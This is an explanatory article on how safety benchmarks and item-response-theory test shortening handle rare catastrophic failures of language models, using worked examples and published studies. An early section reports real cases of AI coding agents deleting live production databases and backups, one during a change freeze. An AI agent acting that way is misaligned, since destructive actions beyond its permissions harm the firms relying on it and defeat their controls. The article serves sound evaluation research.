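# Rare Catastrophic Failures and Informative Test Items in AI Safety Evaluation

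## What is a rare catastrophic failure, and what does a safety test measure?

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for harmful behaviour, usually before release. Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that take in a text, called the prompt, and produce a response. The response may be an answer to a reader or a command to other software. A tester runs the model on a set of prompts, scores the responses and reports a number. A fixed set of prompts that many people run on many models is called a benchmark.

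A rare catastrophic failure is a response that almost never happens but does grave harm when it does. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Benchmarks are bad at detecting such failures. Running a benchmark costs money, so evaluators shorten it by keeping the prompts that best distinguish one model from another. They are likely to drop a prompt that every model handles safely 999,999 times in a million, because it hardly distinguishes the models at all.

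Deleted databases are a useful running example because there are real cases. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database, including data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on all changes. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software firm. The founder said the agent did this with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). To estimate a failure rate from such incidents, one also needs the number of similar tasks that ended without harm.

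### The terms, applied to one assistant

Suppose an AI assistant writes reports and maintains customer databases for small firms. A tester asks it to delete last year's test records, then checks whether the live customer data survived. An item consists of the prompt and the rule for scoring the response. Each attempt at an item is a trial, a term used in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators.

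The judge decides whether a response counts as a failure. It can be a person, a script that counts the surviving rows, or a second language model. The choice of judge affects how many failures are found, since a judge that flags any flaw in the assistant's work will find many, while one that flags only lost customer data may find none in a month.

Language models produce text partly by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. That is why a single prompt can have a failure probability strictly between zero and one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call this probability the query risk:

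Q(c) = P[ h(x; c) = 1 ]

Here c is the fixed prompt, x is a response drawn from the model, and h is the judge, which returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the query risk on the clear-out prompt is 10⁻⁵, the assistant destroys live data on average once in 100,000 attempts.

The input distribution gives the probability that each prompt or situation reaches the model. The failure rate is the query risk averaged over that distribution, so it means little without a stated distribution. A benchmark score is also an average, but over an artificial distribution that usually gives every item the same weight, regardless of how often similar items occur in real use.

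The gap can be large. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and proposed multiplying each benchmark failure rate by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. On their figures, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those asking for sexual content, a ratio of about seven. But the two kinds of request make up 0.05% and 5.93% of a large collection of real chats. Multiplying through gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.0 × 10⁻³ failures per query, a ratio of about 800. (The paper prints 1.2 × 10⁻³ for the second product, which its own inputs do not give.)

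### Rarity and severity

Most benchmarks record how often a failure happens but not how much harm it does. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a badly formatted report and an erased database each count as one failure. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

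Risk engineers have long kept the two apart. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets": scenarios, each with its probability and its consequence. For one scenario, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* multiplies probability by damage to get the expected loss. For an AI system it helps to split the probability in two, into how often a situation arises and how often the model fails once it has arisen. Summing over situations s then gives

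expected harm per request = Σ f(s) × q(s) × v(s)

where f is the situation's frequency (its share of all requests), q is the query risk in that situation, and v is the severity, meaning the average harm one failure does. Here is the sum for the office assistant, with invented numbers and with severity in hours of lost work.

| Situation | Frequency | Query risk | Failures per million requests | Hours lost per failure | Expected hours lost per million requests |
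|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report (failure: wrong format) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 9,000 | 0.1 | 900 |
| Clear out old records (failure: live data deleted) | about 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Clear out old records when the test and live databases share a name (failure: live data deleted) | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The assistant fails about 9,002 times per million requests. Two of those failures are deletions, and they account for 4,000 of the 4,900 hours.

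That result depends heavily on the severity scale. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compute a safety score as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. If we grade the misformatted reports "low" and the deletions "high", the reports contribute 2,250 units of harm and the deletions contribute 2. The deletions then barely affect the total, even though the probabilities are the same as before. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average for a related reason: an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would still score well on it. They note that US aviation regulators set a separate target for catastrophic errors, of one per billion flight hours.

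Real inputs are hard to get, but rough ones can still be useful. Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly copyright liability of a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo. They multiplied a 0.6% benchmark failure rate by the share of relevant adversarial queries (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and about $31,600 in damages per case. The product is on the order of $10,000 a year. They offer it as an illustration, and any of the factors could be far off, but it shows that a failure rate below 1% means little without the other factors.

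### Two places where rarity can sit

The two deletion failures in the table contribute equally to the failure rate and to the expected harm, but a tester would have to look for them in different ways.

In the middle row, the input is ordinary and the failure is a rare draw from the model's many possible responses. A tester who tries the clear-out prompt once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, and repeating it 10,000 times would give about a 10% chance of seeing a deletion. In the bottom row, the input is rare, but the assistant deletes the live database every time the two databases share a name. Repeating the ordinary prompt will never reveal this failure, while a tester who thinks of the shared name needs only one attempt. The remedies also differ. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that failures on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks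 permit targeted mitigation, while failures that land on different tasks in each run do not. The firm could block deletions whenever two databases share a name, but no such simple rule would catch the one bad response in 100,000.

Researchers tend to study one source of chance at a time. The Alignment Research Center writes the model's action as M(x), a single action for each input x, so in its notation the only chance is in which input arrives. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mostly hold the prompt fixed and study how often a specified failure appears.

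Many tests take only one response per prompt, so they can easily miss harmful responses that a model gives rarely. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, none disguised to trick the model, to five models trained to refuse. When they took a single response, built from the most probable text fragment at each step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A language model judged the responses, and with 10,000 responses per request, even a very low rate of false alarms would add some requests to those totals, but false alarms seem unlikely to explain a jump this large.

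In practice the two kinds of rarity occur together. The same researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model, and the estimated query risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it ranged from about 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A tester therefore can't reliably infer the query risk of one wording from that of a similar one, and has to vary the inputs as well as repeat them.

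### From one response to a whole deployment

Suppose each response fails with probability p. It is then safe with probability 1 − p, and n independent responses are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is what remains:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 10⁻⁶, one failure per million responses:

| Number of responses, n | Expected number of failures, np | Probability of at least one failure |
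|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

In the middle row, the expected number of failures is one, but a failure is not guaranteed. If a service handles a million such requests a day, about 37% of days will pass without a failure and about 26% will bring two or more. In the bottom row, the probability of no failures in a billion responses has 434 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

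A test of a thousand prompts corresponds to the top row, and deployment often corresponds to the bottom one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. ChatGPT users alone sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At p = 10⁻⁶, that volume would mean about 2,500 failures a day. A model can therefore pass a thousand-prompt test without a single failure and still fail every day in use, even if the test prompts are a fair sample of real ones.

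The formula assumes independent trials that all have the same p. If each request is drawn independently from the input distribution, p is the failure rate. For a known list of queries with different risks, Jones and colleagues use the more general form 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which is 1 minus the product of each query's chance of being safe. The independence assumption is less likely to hold, because one faulty update can reach every customer at once and cause failures to cluster.

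### Four aims of a test

The network of government evaluators advises testers to decide why they are testing before anything else, because the purpose shapes every later decision, from the choice of benchmark to the scoring. A test for rare failures can have any of four aims. The tester's aim determines whether a shortened test has lost anything important and whether a given method for rare failures is any good.

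- Ranking models. The tester wants to know which of several assistants is safer by the benchmark's scoring. Useful items are those on which the assistants' results differ, and Fisher information, a measure of how much one response should narrow an estimate, puts a number on that usefulness.
- Estimating a failure rate. The tester wants the number itself, say two deletions per million requests, with a margin of error. This takes a stated input distribution and, with ordinary sampling, enough trials to see failures. OpenAI's test of its o1 model, which Reichherzer and colleagues cite, ran a deception monitor over responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts and flagged 0.17% of them, so about 170 flagged responses stand behind the estimate.
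- Bounding a failure rate. Here the tester wants to be able to state, at a chosen level of confidence, that the rate lies below some limit. A run with no failures can support such a statement, and the limit falls as the number of trials grows.
- Finding an example. One deletion, reached by any means, proves that the assistant can delete live data, and gives the developer something to repair. It does not reveal how often users would meet the same failure.

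Reichherzer and colleagues trained a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to write a more secure check of secret passcodes. Two thousand responses from either the original or the trained copy typically contained no failures. This put an upper limit on each model's failure rate, but it could not show whether the training had made failures rarer. They needed a few hundred thousand responses in total to find out.

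## How does information-maximizing item selection work?

Ranking models takes far fewer responses than measuring a rare failure rate, and evaluators can cut the number further by choosing items well. The usual method comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students without making every student answer every question.

### From exam scores to ability

A raw exam score depends on the exam as well as the student. Someone who gets 80% on an easy exam might get 50% on a hard one the next day without having forgotten anything. In *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, Lord (1951) observed that the characteristics of a test's items can sharply change the distribution of scores, and developed a theory of how scores relate to the trait being measured. That theory grew into item response theory.

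The central idea of item response theory is that an examinee's ability stays the same whichever tasks the examiner picks, even though the score changes (Hambleton and Jones, 1993, *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*). Older methods measured an item's difficulty by the share of examinees who passed it, so the same item seemed easier when a stronger class sat the exam. Item response theory puts examinees and items on one scale, so an examiner can compare two students who answered different questions.

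*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) apply the theory to AI safety benchmarks. In both, language models are the examinees and safe responses are the right answers.

### The two-parameter model

Both studies use the same formula for the chance that a model responds safely to an item:

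P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is the model's ability, which on a safety benchmark means how safe it is by that benchmark's scoring. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time, and the discrimination a is how sharply the chance of passing depends on ability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability.

If an item has b = 1 and a = 2, a model at θ = 0 passes it with probability 0.12 and a model at θ = 2 passes it with probability 0.88, so a single response is good evidence about which model produced it. If a = 0.5 instead, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, and the response is much weaker evidence.

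To fit the formula, researchers arrange past results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, leaving out items on which the models hardly differ. Each cell contains 1 for a safe response or 0 for an unsafe one. Software then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best account for the table. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers usually assume that abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The values of a and b therefore describe an item relative to the models in the table, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as intrinsic properties of the item.

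Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took one response per model and item, with the software set to pick the most probable text fragment at each step. A fitted P of 0.9 therefore means that about nine in ten models of that ability should pass the item, not that a single model would fail one in ten attempts at the same prompt.

The formula also assumes that a single ability governs every item, and that once θ is fixed, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. As a general rule, Hambleton and Jones suggest fitting it to more than 500 examinees, but the two safety studies had between 29 and 192 models per benchmark. With so few models, some items will perfectly separate the safer models from the less safe ones by chance, and their estimated a then goes towards infinity.

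Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their models into two halves, fitting each half separately, and taking the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on the HarmBench benchmark. Adding a prior, a starting assumption that pulls extreme values back towards ordinary ones, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. So even the corrected fits overestimate the discrimination of the items that a selection method is most likely to pick.

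### Why information peaks at even odds

How much should one response narrow the estimate of θ? That depends on how fast P changes with ability and on how noisy the response is. For this model, the slope of the curve is aP(1 − P). The variance of a pass-or-fail response is P(1 − P). Fisher information is the slope squared, divided by the variance:

I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

Since P(1 − P) equals ¼ − (P − ½)², it is largest when P = ½, where the information is a²/4. The noise is also greatest at that point, but the slope enters the formula squared and outweighs it. If a model is almost certain to pass an item, the tester can predict the result and learns little from running it.

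Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(total information). The table shows how many items it takes to reach a standard error of 0.5 if every item has a = 1 and the same chance of a safe response.

| Chance of a safe response, P | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 405 |

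Discrimination matters even more, because it is squared in the information formula. With a = 2, four items at P = 0.5 would provide as much information as the sixteen in the top row.

### The adaptive loop

An item's information depends on θ, which the tester doesn't know at the start. Adaptive testing gets around this by estimating θ as it goes:

1. Start from a guess at the model's ability, usually the average, 0.
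2. Work out how much information each unused item has at the current estimate, and give the model the item with the most.
3. Judge the response safe or unsafe.
4. Re-estimate θ from all the responses so far.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of items or once the standard error is small enough.

Suppose a tester has three items in which an office assistant must delete some test records. The labels on the test and live databases are clear in the first item, vague in the second, and misleading in the third. The numbers are invented, and assistants fail these items far more often than they failed the clear-out request in the earlier example.

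| Item | b | a | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.49 | Information at θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labels | −1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Vague labels | 0 | 1.5 | 0.56 | already used | already used |
| Misleading labels | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.78 | already used |

The estimate starts at 0. The item with vague labels has the lowest discrimination of the three, but it has the most information because an average assistant has an even chance of passing it. Suppose the assistant passes.

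The tester now updates the estimate using Spagliardi and colleagues' method. Each response pulls the estimate by a(x − P), where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so a surprising response pulls harder. A prior, which here assumes that abilities vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, pulls the estimate back toward 0 by θ. After one safe response, the two pulls balance at θ = 0.49, where P is 0.675 and the response's upward pull of 1.5 × (1 − 0.675) = 0.49 equals the prior's downward pull. The standard error has fallen from 1 to 0.82.

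At an estimate of 0.49, the item with misleading labels provides about four times as much information as the one with clear labels, so the tester gives it next. The assistant fails it, and the estimate drops to 0.25 and the standard error to 0.68. Only the item with clear labels remains. The assistant had a 92% chance of passing it according to the formula, and does pass. This raises the estimate to just 0.31 and lowers the standard error to 0.64. A pool of hundreds of items would have contained a more informative one.

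If the assistant had failed the first item, the estimate would have gone to −0.49 and the item with clear labels would have come second.

### Fixed short tests

A tester can also choose the items in advance and give the same ones to every model. Hambleton and Jones describe a procedure for this that exam designers have used for decades. The designer first decides how much information the test should have at each level of ability, then adds items where it has too little, recalculating the total after each one. Spagliardi and colleagues use an automated version that at each step adds the item that most reduces the summed standard errors of the models used for fitting.

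A fixed test measures some models more precisely than others. If the tester above could keep only two items and chose the vague and the misleading labels, the standard error would be about 0.65 for an assistant at θ = 1 but 0.84 for one at θ = −1, which would fail the misleading labels almost every time. An adaptive test would give the weaker assistant the clear labels instead. But a fixed test is easier to run and share. The tester can send all the items at once, without judging each response before picking the next item, and can compare models on identical questions.

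Fixed tests may also work less well on new kinds of model. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) fitted items for tasks such as summarizing and translation on 14 models from three developers, then ranked three models from other developers. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The adaptive test averaged 0.76, the fixed one 0.63 and random items 0.58. The fixed test ranked the new models perfectly on five of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, but it got more pairs wrong than right on both versions of TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. I would treat these averages as rough, because three models make only three pairs and reversing one pair changes τ by 0.67.

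Both kinds of short test require first running many models on the full benchmark to fit the items. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method saves enough work to offset this after about 70 further model evaluations.

### Six safety benchmarks

Researchers first used these methods on benchmarks of what models can do. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues combined item response theory with adaptive testing in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). Compared with choosing items at random, their method cut the mean rank distance, a measure of how far models land from their proper ranks, by 9.9 with 10 items but only 0.8 with 500. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports that a similar system, ATLAS, needed 41 items to approximate the ability estimates from the full HellaSwag commonsense benchmark.

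Spagliardi and colleagues carried Hofmann's method over to six safety benchmarks. They took existing results for four of them, covering 77 to 82 models each, and ran 29 models themselves on the two that are multiple-choice. For each benchmark they repeatedly set aside ten models at random, fitted the items on the rest, and gave the ten a short test. They then compared the order of the ten models on the short test with their order on the full benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

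ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places by which each model's two ranks differ. They averaged the result, which they call Agreement, over 70 to 100 random choices of the ten models. A perfect match scores 1. With ten models, a score of 0.9 leaves room for errors that a buyer or regulator might care about. If the safest model fell to fourth place and the order was otherwise correct, Agreement would still be 0.93.

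The table gives the results at the smallest test length tried at which adaptive testing reached 0.90. Adaptive testing never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row gives the results at the last length tried. The last column is the better of two random baselines, one that ranks models by raw score and one that ranks them by estimated ability.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
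|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | about 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The most striking result is for AIR-Bench, which covers 314 categories of risk. Six items can cover only a few of them, so the result depends on models that are safer in one category mostly being safer in the others. Much of the reduction in test length comes from this redundancy, and random selection would achieve it too. With 38 items, Agreement was 0.93 for random selection and 0.94 for adaptive selection. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items. Adaptive testing uses them up quickly, and a larger random sample starts to include them by chance.

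On HarmBench, which consists of direct requests for harmful help, random items did about as well as chosen ones. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmark is easy to compress.

SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in seven categories, is a more serious exception. Adaptive testing was well ahead with 19 items (0.71 against 0.46), but random items matched it at around 70 and passed 0.90 at around 556, while adaptive testing was still at 0.82 with about 3,000. One apparent reason is that the items' parameters came from only 19 models, so many of the items that looked best probably had high discrimination by luck. Picking purely by information also seems to have concentrated the test on a narrow part of the benchmark, since a fixed test of the same length reached 0.91 when it had to draw equally from easy and hard items, but 0.82 without that rule.

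To predict which benchmarks will behave like this, Spagliardi and colleagues propose looking at how much discrimination varies between items, since selection can only help if some items are much better than others. They measure this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, but it doesn't predict very well. SafetyBench has one of the highest values (0.93), yet random selection did better there in the end. Adaptive testing had a clear advantage on SimpleSafetyTests, which has the lowest value (0.46).

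Running 29 models on all 12,708 multiple-choice items cost about $100, so a shorter test would save little money. The case for a shorter test is stronger when people have to judge the responses, or when developers want to test every version of a model during training.

### 192 models and three abilities

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a larger study, collecting responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. The benchmarks cover refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness, and over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests that look harmful.

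They first asked whether safety is a single ability, as the two-parameter model assumes. They estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis, which tries to explain a set of correlated measurements with a smaller number of underlying quantities. For the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

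- Refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both of which reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones, correlates negatively with both, at about −0.7. A model that refuses more of everything does better on the first two and worse on OR-Bench-Hard.
- Truthfulness. This factor links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, and has almost no correlation with refusal strictness.
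- Contextual harm. This links AdvBench, which contains harmful requests, with a health benchmark, Health-ORSC. They are also the only two of the eight that score responses by searching for fixed strings of text, so the shared scoring method could account for part of the factor.

The third factor is the least certain because one of their statistical criteria favoured two factors, and they regard "at least two" as the firm conclusion. Two factors are enough to rule out a single safety ability across the whole set, though a single θ can still work well within one benchmark.

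They then tested how much they could shorten each benchmark. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the items on three quarters of the models and tried short tests on the remaining quarter. Their main measure was the error in predicting a model's score on the full benchmark, and their secondary measure was rank correlation.

About ten adaptive items could replace HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, reducing the number of items by 97% to 99%. The error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.92 to 0.94. At 25 items the error was only 4% to 21% lower, and by 50 items random subsets matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

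They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors. The test for truthfulness improved the ranking most, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.67 for random items. The difference was slight for contextual harm (0.89 compared with 0.87).

A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describes the paper's savings as agreeing with those of Spagliardi and colleagues. The two studies do agree overall, and both find that careful selection helps mainly when the test is very short. HarmBench is a partial exception, where selection helped in one study but not in the other. The studies used different models, different numbers of HarmBench items and different measures of success, any of which could explain the difference.

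### What the short tests reproduce

Both studies count a short test as successful if it recovers the result of the long one. Spagliardi and colleagues try to recover the full benchmark's ranking of the models, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly try to recover the full score. Neither study compares short-test results with harm in real use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a successful short test is not evidence that the original benchmark predicts how safely a model behaves in use, and that the short test's items may be less informative about later models.

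A short test inherits the flaws of the full one. Spagliardi and colleagues reduced every graded judgement to safe or unsafe before fitting, and on the benchmarks with a language model as judge, they counted a response as safe only if it got the top grade. They list the loss of severity information as a limitation. A short test can't recover that information, however closely it matches the full score.

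The full score may not be a sensible target. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard partly cancelled out the benchmarks that reward refusal, and 25 random items recovered the resulting ranking with a correlation of only 0.65. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, so that a high score always meant stricter refusal, raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any of their item-selection methods achieved.

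## Does choosing informative items discard the rare failures?

Choosing informative items does discard most of the rare failures, although a full benchmark would miss many of them too. Fisher information is highest for items that a model has an even chance of passing. A tester who maximizes it therefore skips the items that the model almost always handles safely, which are the ones where its failures are rare.

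### Two items, one assistant

Suppose an office assistant has an ability of θ = 2, and a tester has two items, both with discrimination a = 1.5. The report item asks for a report in an awkward format and has difficulty b = 2. The deletion item asks the assistant to clear out old test records, and the assistant fails it by deleting live data. It is easy, with b = −2. The two-parameter formula gives:

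| Item | Difficulty, b | Chance of failure | Information about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 2 | 50% | 0.5625 |
| Deletion | −2 | 0.25% | 0.0055 |

One response to the report item tells the tester as much about θ as 101 responses to the deletion item.

The general pattern follows from the information formula. If p is the probability of failure, the information is a²p(1 − p). When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so

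I ≈ a²p

Halving the failure probability therefore halves the information. If the assistant deleted live data once in a million attempts, the tester would need 250,000 responses to the deletion item to learn as much as from one response to the report item. With a reasonable pool of items, an adaptive test would never give this assistant the deletion item.

Methods other than item response theory can have the same bias. Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a simplified version of DISCO, which ranks items by how much the models disagree on them, measured by entropy. An item that 0.25% of models fail has about a fortieth of the entropy of an item that half of them fail.

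The mathematics is correct. The deletion item is poor evidence about θ, so a tester who only wants to rank assistants should leave it out.

### Changing the target from ability to harm

Fisher information is always about a stated quantity, which here was ability. Suppose the tester instead wants to know the expected harm per request, which is again the sum of frequency × query risk × severity, or f × p × v.

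With n responses to an item, the estimate of p has variance p(1 − p)/n. The item then adds (fv)²p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the total, and one more response reduces that contribution by about (fv)²p(1 − p)/n². If the reduction were larger for one item than for another, the tester could improve the estimate by moving a response to it. At the best split the reductions are equal, which means that

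n ∝ f × v × √(p(1 − p))

Statisticians call the general form of this rule Neyman allocation. The studies of short safety tests do not use it to weight items by severity, so that application is an inference from the formula.

Suppose the two requests are equally common, and a badly formatted report has a severity of 1 and a deletion a severity of 10,000. (The ratio was 20,000 in the earlier table of hours lost.) The square root is 0.5 for the report item and about 0.05 for the deletion item, so a tester who wants to measure harm should collect 10,000 × 0.05 / 0.5, or about 1,000, times as many responses to the deletion item as to the report item. The tester who wanted to measure ability preferred the report item by a hundred to one.

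With a total of 10,000 responses, the harm rule assigns about ten to the report item and the rest to the deletion item. The expected harm is 12.6 units per request, and the standard error of the estimate is 2.5. If the tester instead assigned a hundred responses to the report item for every one assigned to the deletion item, the standard error would be 25, about twice the expected harm.

Awkwardly, the rule requires a value for p in advance. A tester who sees no deletions in a small pilot and enters p = 0 will conclude that the deletion item should get no further responses. It is safer to enter the highest failure probability that is plausible given the pilot results.

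A large share of the responses doesn't guarantee a useful estimate either. At p = 10⁻⁶, the deletion item should still get 20 times as many responses as the report item, but its roughly 9,500 responses would be expected to produce only about 0.01 deletions.

### What disappears before selection starts

A selection method can only choose from the items and results it receives, and by then researchers have already removed a good deal.

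Item selection starts by removing items that every model passes or every model fails. Such items don't distinguish between the models, and their fitted difficulty tends towards infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began with 5,255 items and kept 5,067 after dropping those that had no variation or no usable responses. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. With fewer than 99 models, a single dissenting response exceeds that threshold, so in practice the rule removes only the items on which all models agree.

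The share can be larger elsewhere. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice items, many of which ask which of two or more responses is better. They dropped 1,685 items, or 8%, because every generative model gave the same answer. The models answered most of these items correctly, and a large share of the dropped items came from the safety subsets.

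Selecting for informative items removes those that every model passes, where one might look for failures that are rare in every model. It also removes items that every model fails, which is a worse loss because they may show a danger that no developer has fixed.

In their summarizing and translation tasks, Balkır and colleagues also drop any item on which weaker models tend to score higher than stronger ones. The priors in the two safety studies have a similar effect. They allow only positive discrimination, so an item that mainly the safest models fail would probably get a discrimination value near zero. This is sensible for ranking models, but on a safety benchmark such an item could reveal a failure to which otherwise safe models are prone, so someone should read it before discarding it.

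Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't record how severe a failure is. Balkır and colleagues show that adaptive testing can work with scores anywhere between 0 and 1, which keeps partial credit. However, the information formula they use still peaks at an expected score of 0.5 and shrinks towards both ends. A scale from 0 to 1 also leaves little room to record large differences in severity. If a deletion scores 0 and is 10,000 times as bad as a formatting error, the formatting error has to score 0.9999.

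The most important loss of information about rare failures occurs because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collect only one response per item at zero temperature, the setting that always picks the most probable text fragment. Suppose one assistant would delete live data in 0.25% of ordinary attempts and another in one attempt per million. At zero temperature both will almost certainly respond safely and get a 1 in the table, so the table doesn't show that the first is 2,500 times as dangerous on this request.

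A fitted failure probability of 0.25% therefore means that 0.25% of models with the same ability are expected to fail the item. This could be because every such model fails once in 400 attempts, or because one model in 400 fails every time. One response per model is not enough to tell these cases apart, and they need quite different fixes.

Random responses would help only a little. If 192 models each had a query risk of 0.25% on an item and each gave one random response, the researchers would have a 62% chance of seeing no failures and dropping the item for lack of variation. At a query risk of one in a million, that chance would be 99.98%.

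A single unexpected failure in the table is also hard to interpret. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses again from the same hosted models, scores changed on a median of 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer and 25% of those in TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording can change the judge's verdict. Both rates are much higher than a failure probability of 0.25%, so a single failure could be noise.

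### The case for informative items

One good reply to these objections is that adaptive testing gives a very safe model the items it is most likely to fail. At θ = 2, the assistant fails the report item half the time. A random sample from a mostly easy benchmark would produce far fewer failures.

Many models now score close to the maximum. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by nearly five units of ability. The finer ability scale rests on few observations, though, since a score of 0.999 on 1,000 items means a single unsafe response.

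The second reply is that rare failures can be estimated without being observed, if the fitted curve is right. Under the formula, the odds of failure are e^(−a(θ − b)), so a good estimate of θ gives the failure probability on every item, including the easy ones. With a = 1.5, eight responses to items with even odds of failure reduce the standard error of θ to about 0.47. A one-standard-error change in θ then changes the estimated deletion probability by a factor of about two. A tester who only repeated the deletion item would need about 400 attempts on average to see one deletion.

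The third reply is that shortening a test cannot lose failures that the longer test did not catch. For a benchmark of 1,000 easy items, one can compare the chance of seeing at least one failure when a model answers every item once with the chance when it answers only ten randomly chosen items once each.

| Failure to be found | Chance of seeing it, all 1,000 items | Chance of seeing it, ten random items |
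|---|---|---|
| Query risk of 0.25% on every item | 92% | 2.5% |
| Query risk of 10⁻⁴ on every item | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Query risk of 10⁻⁶ on every item | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| One item that the model always fails | 100% | 1% |

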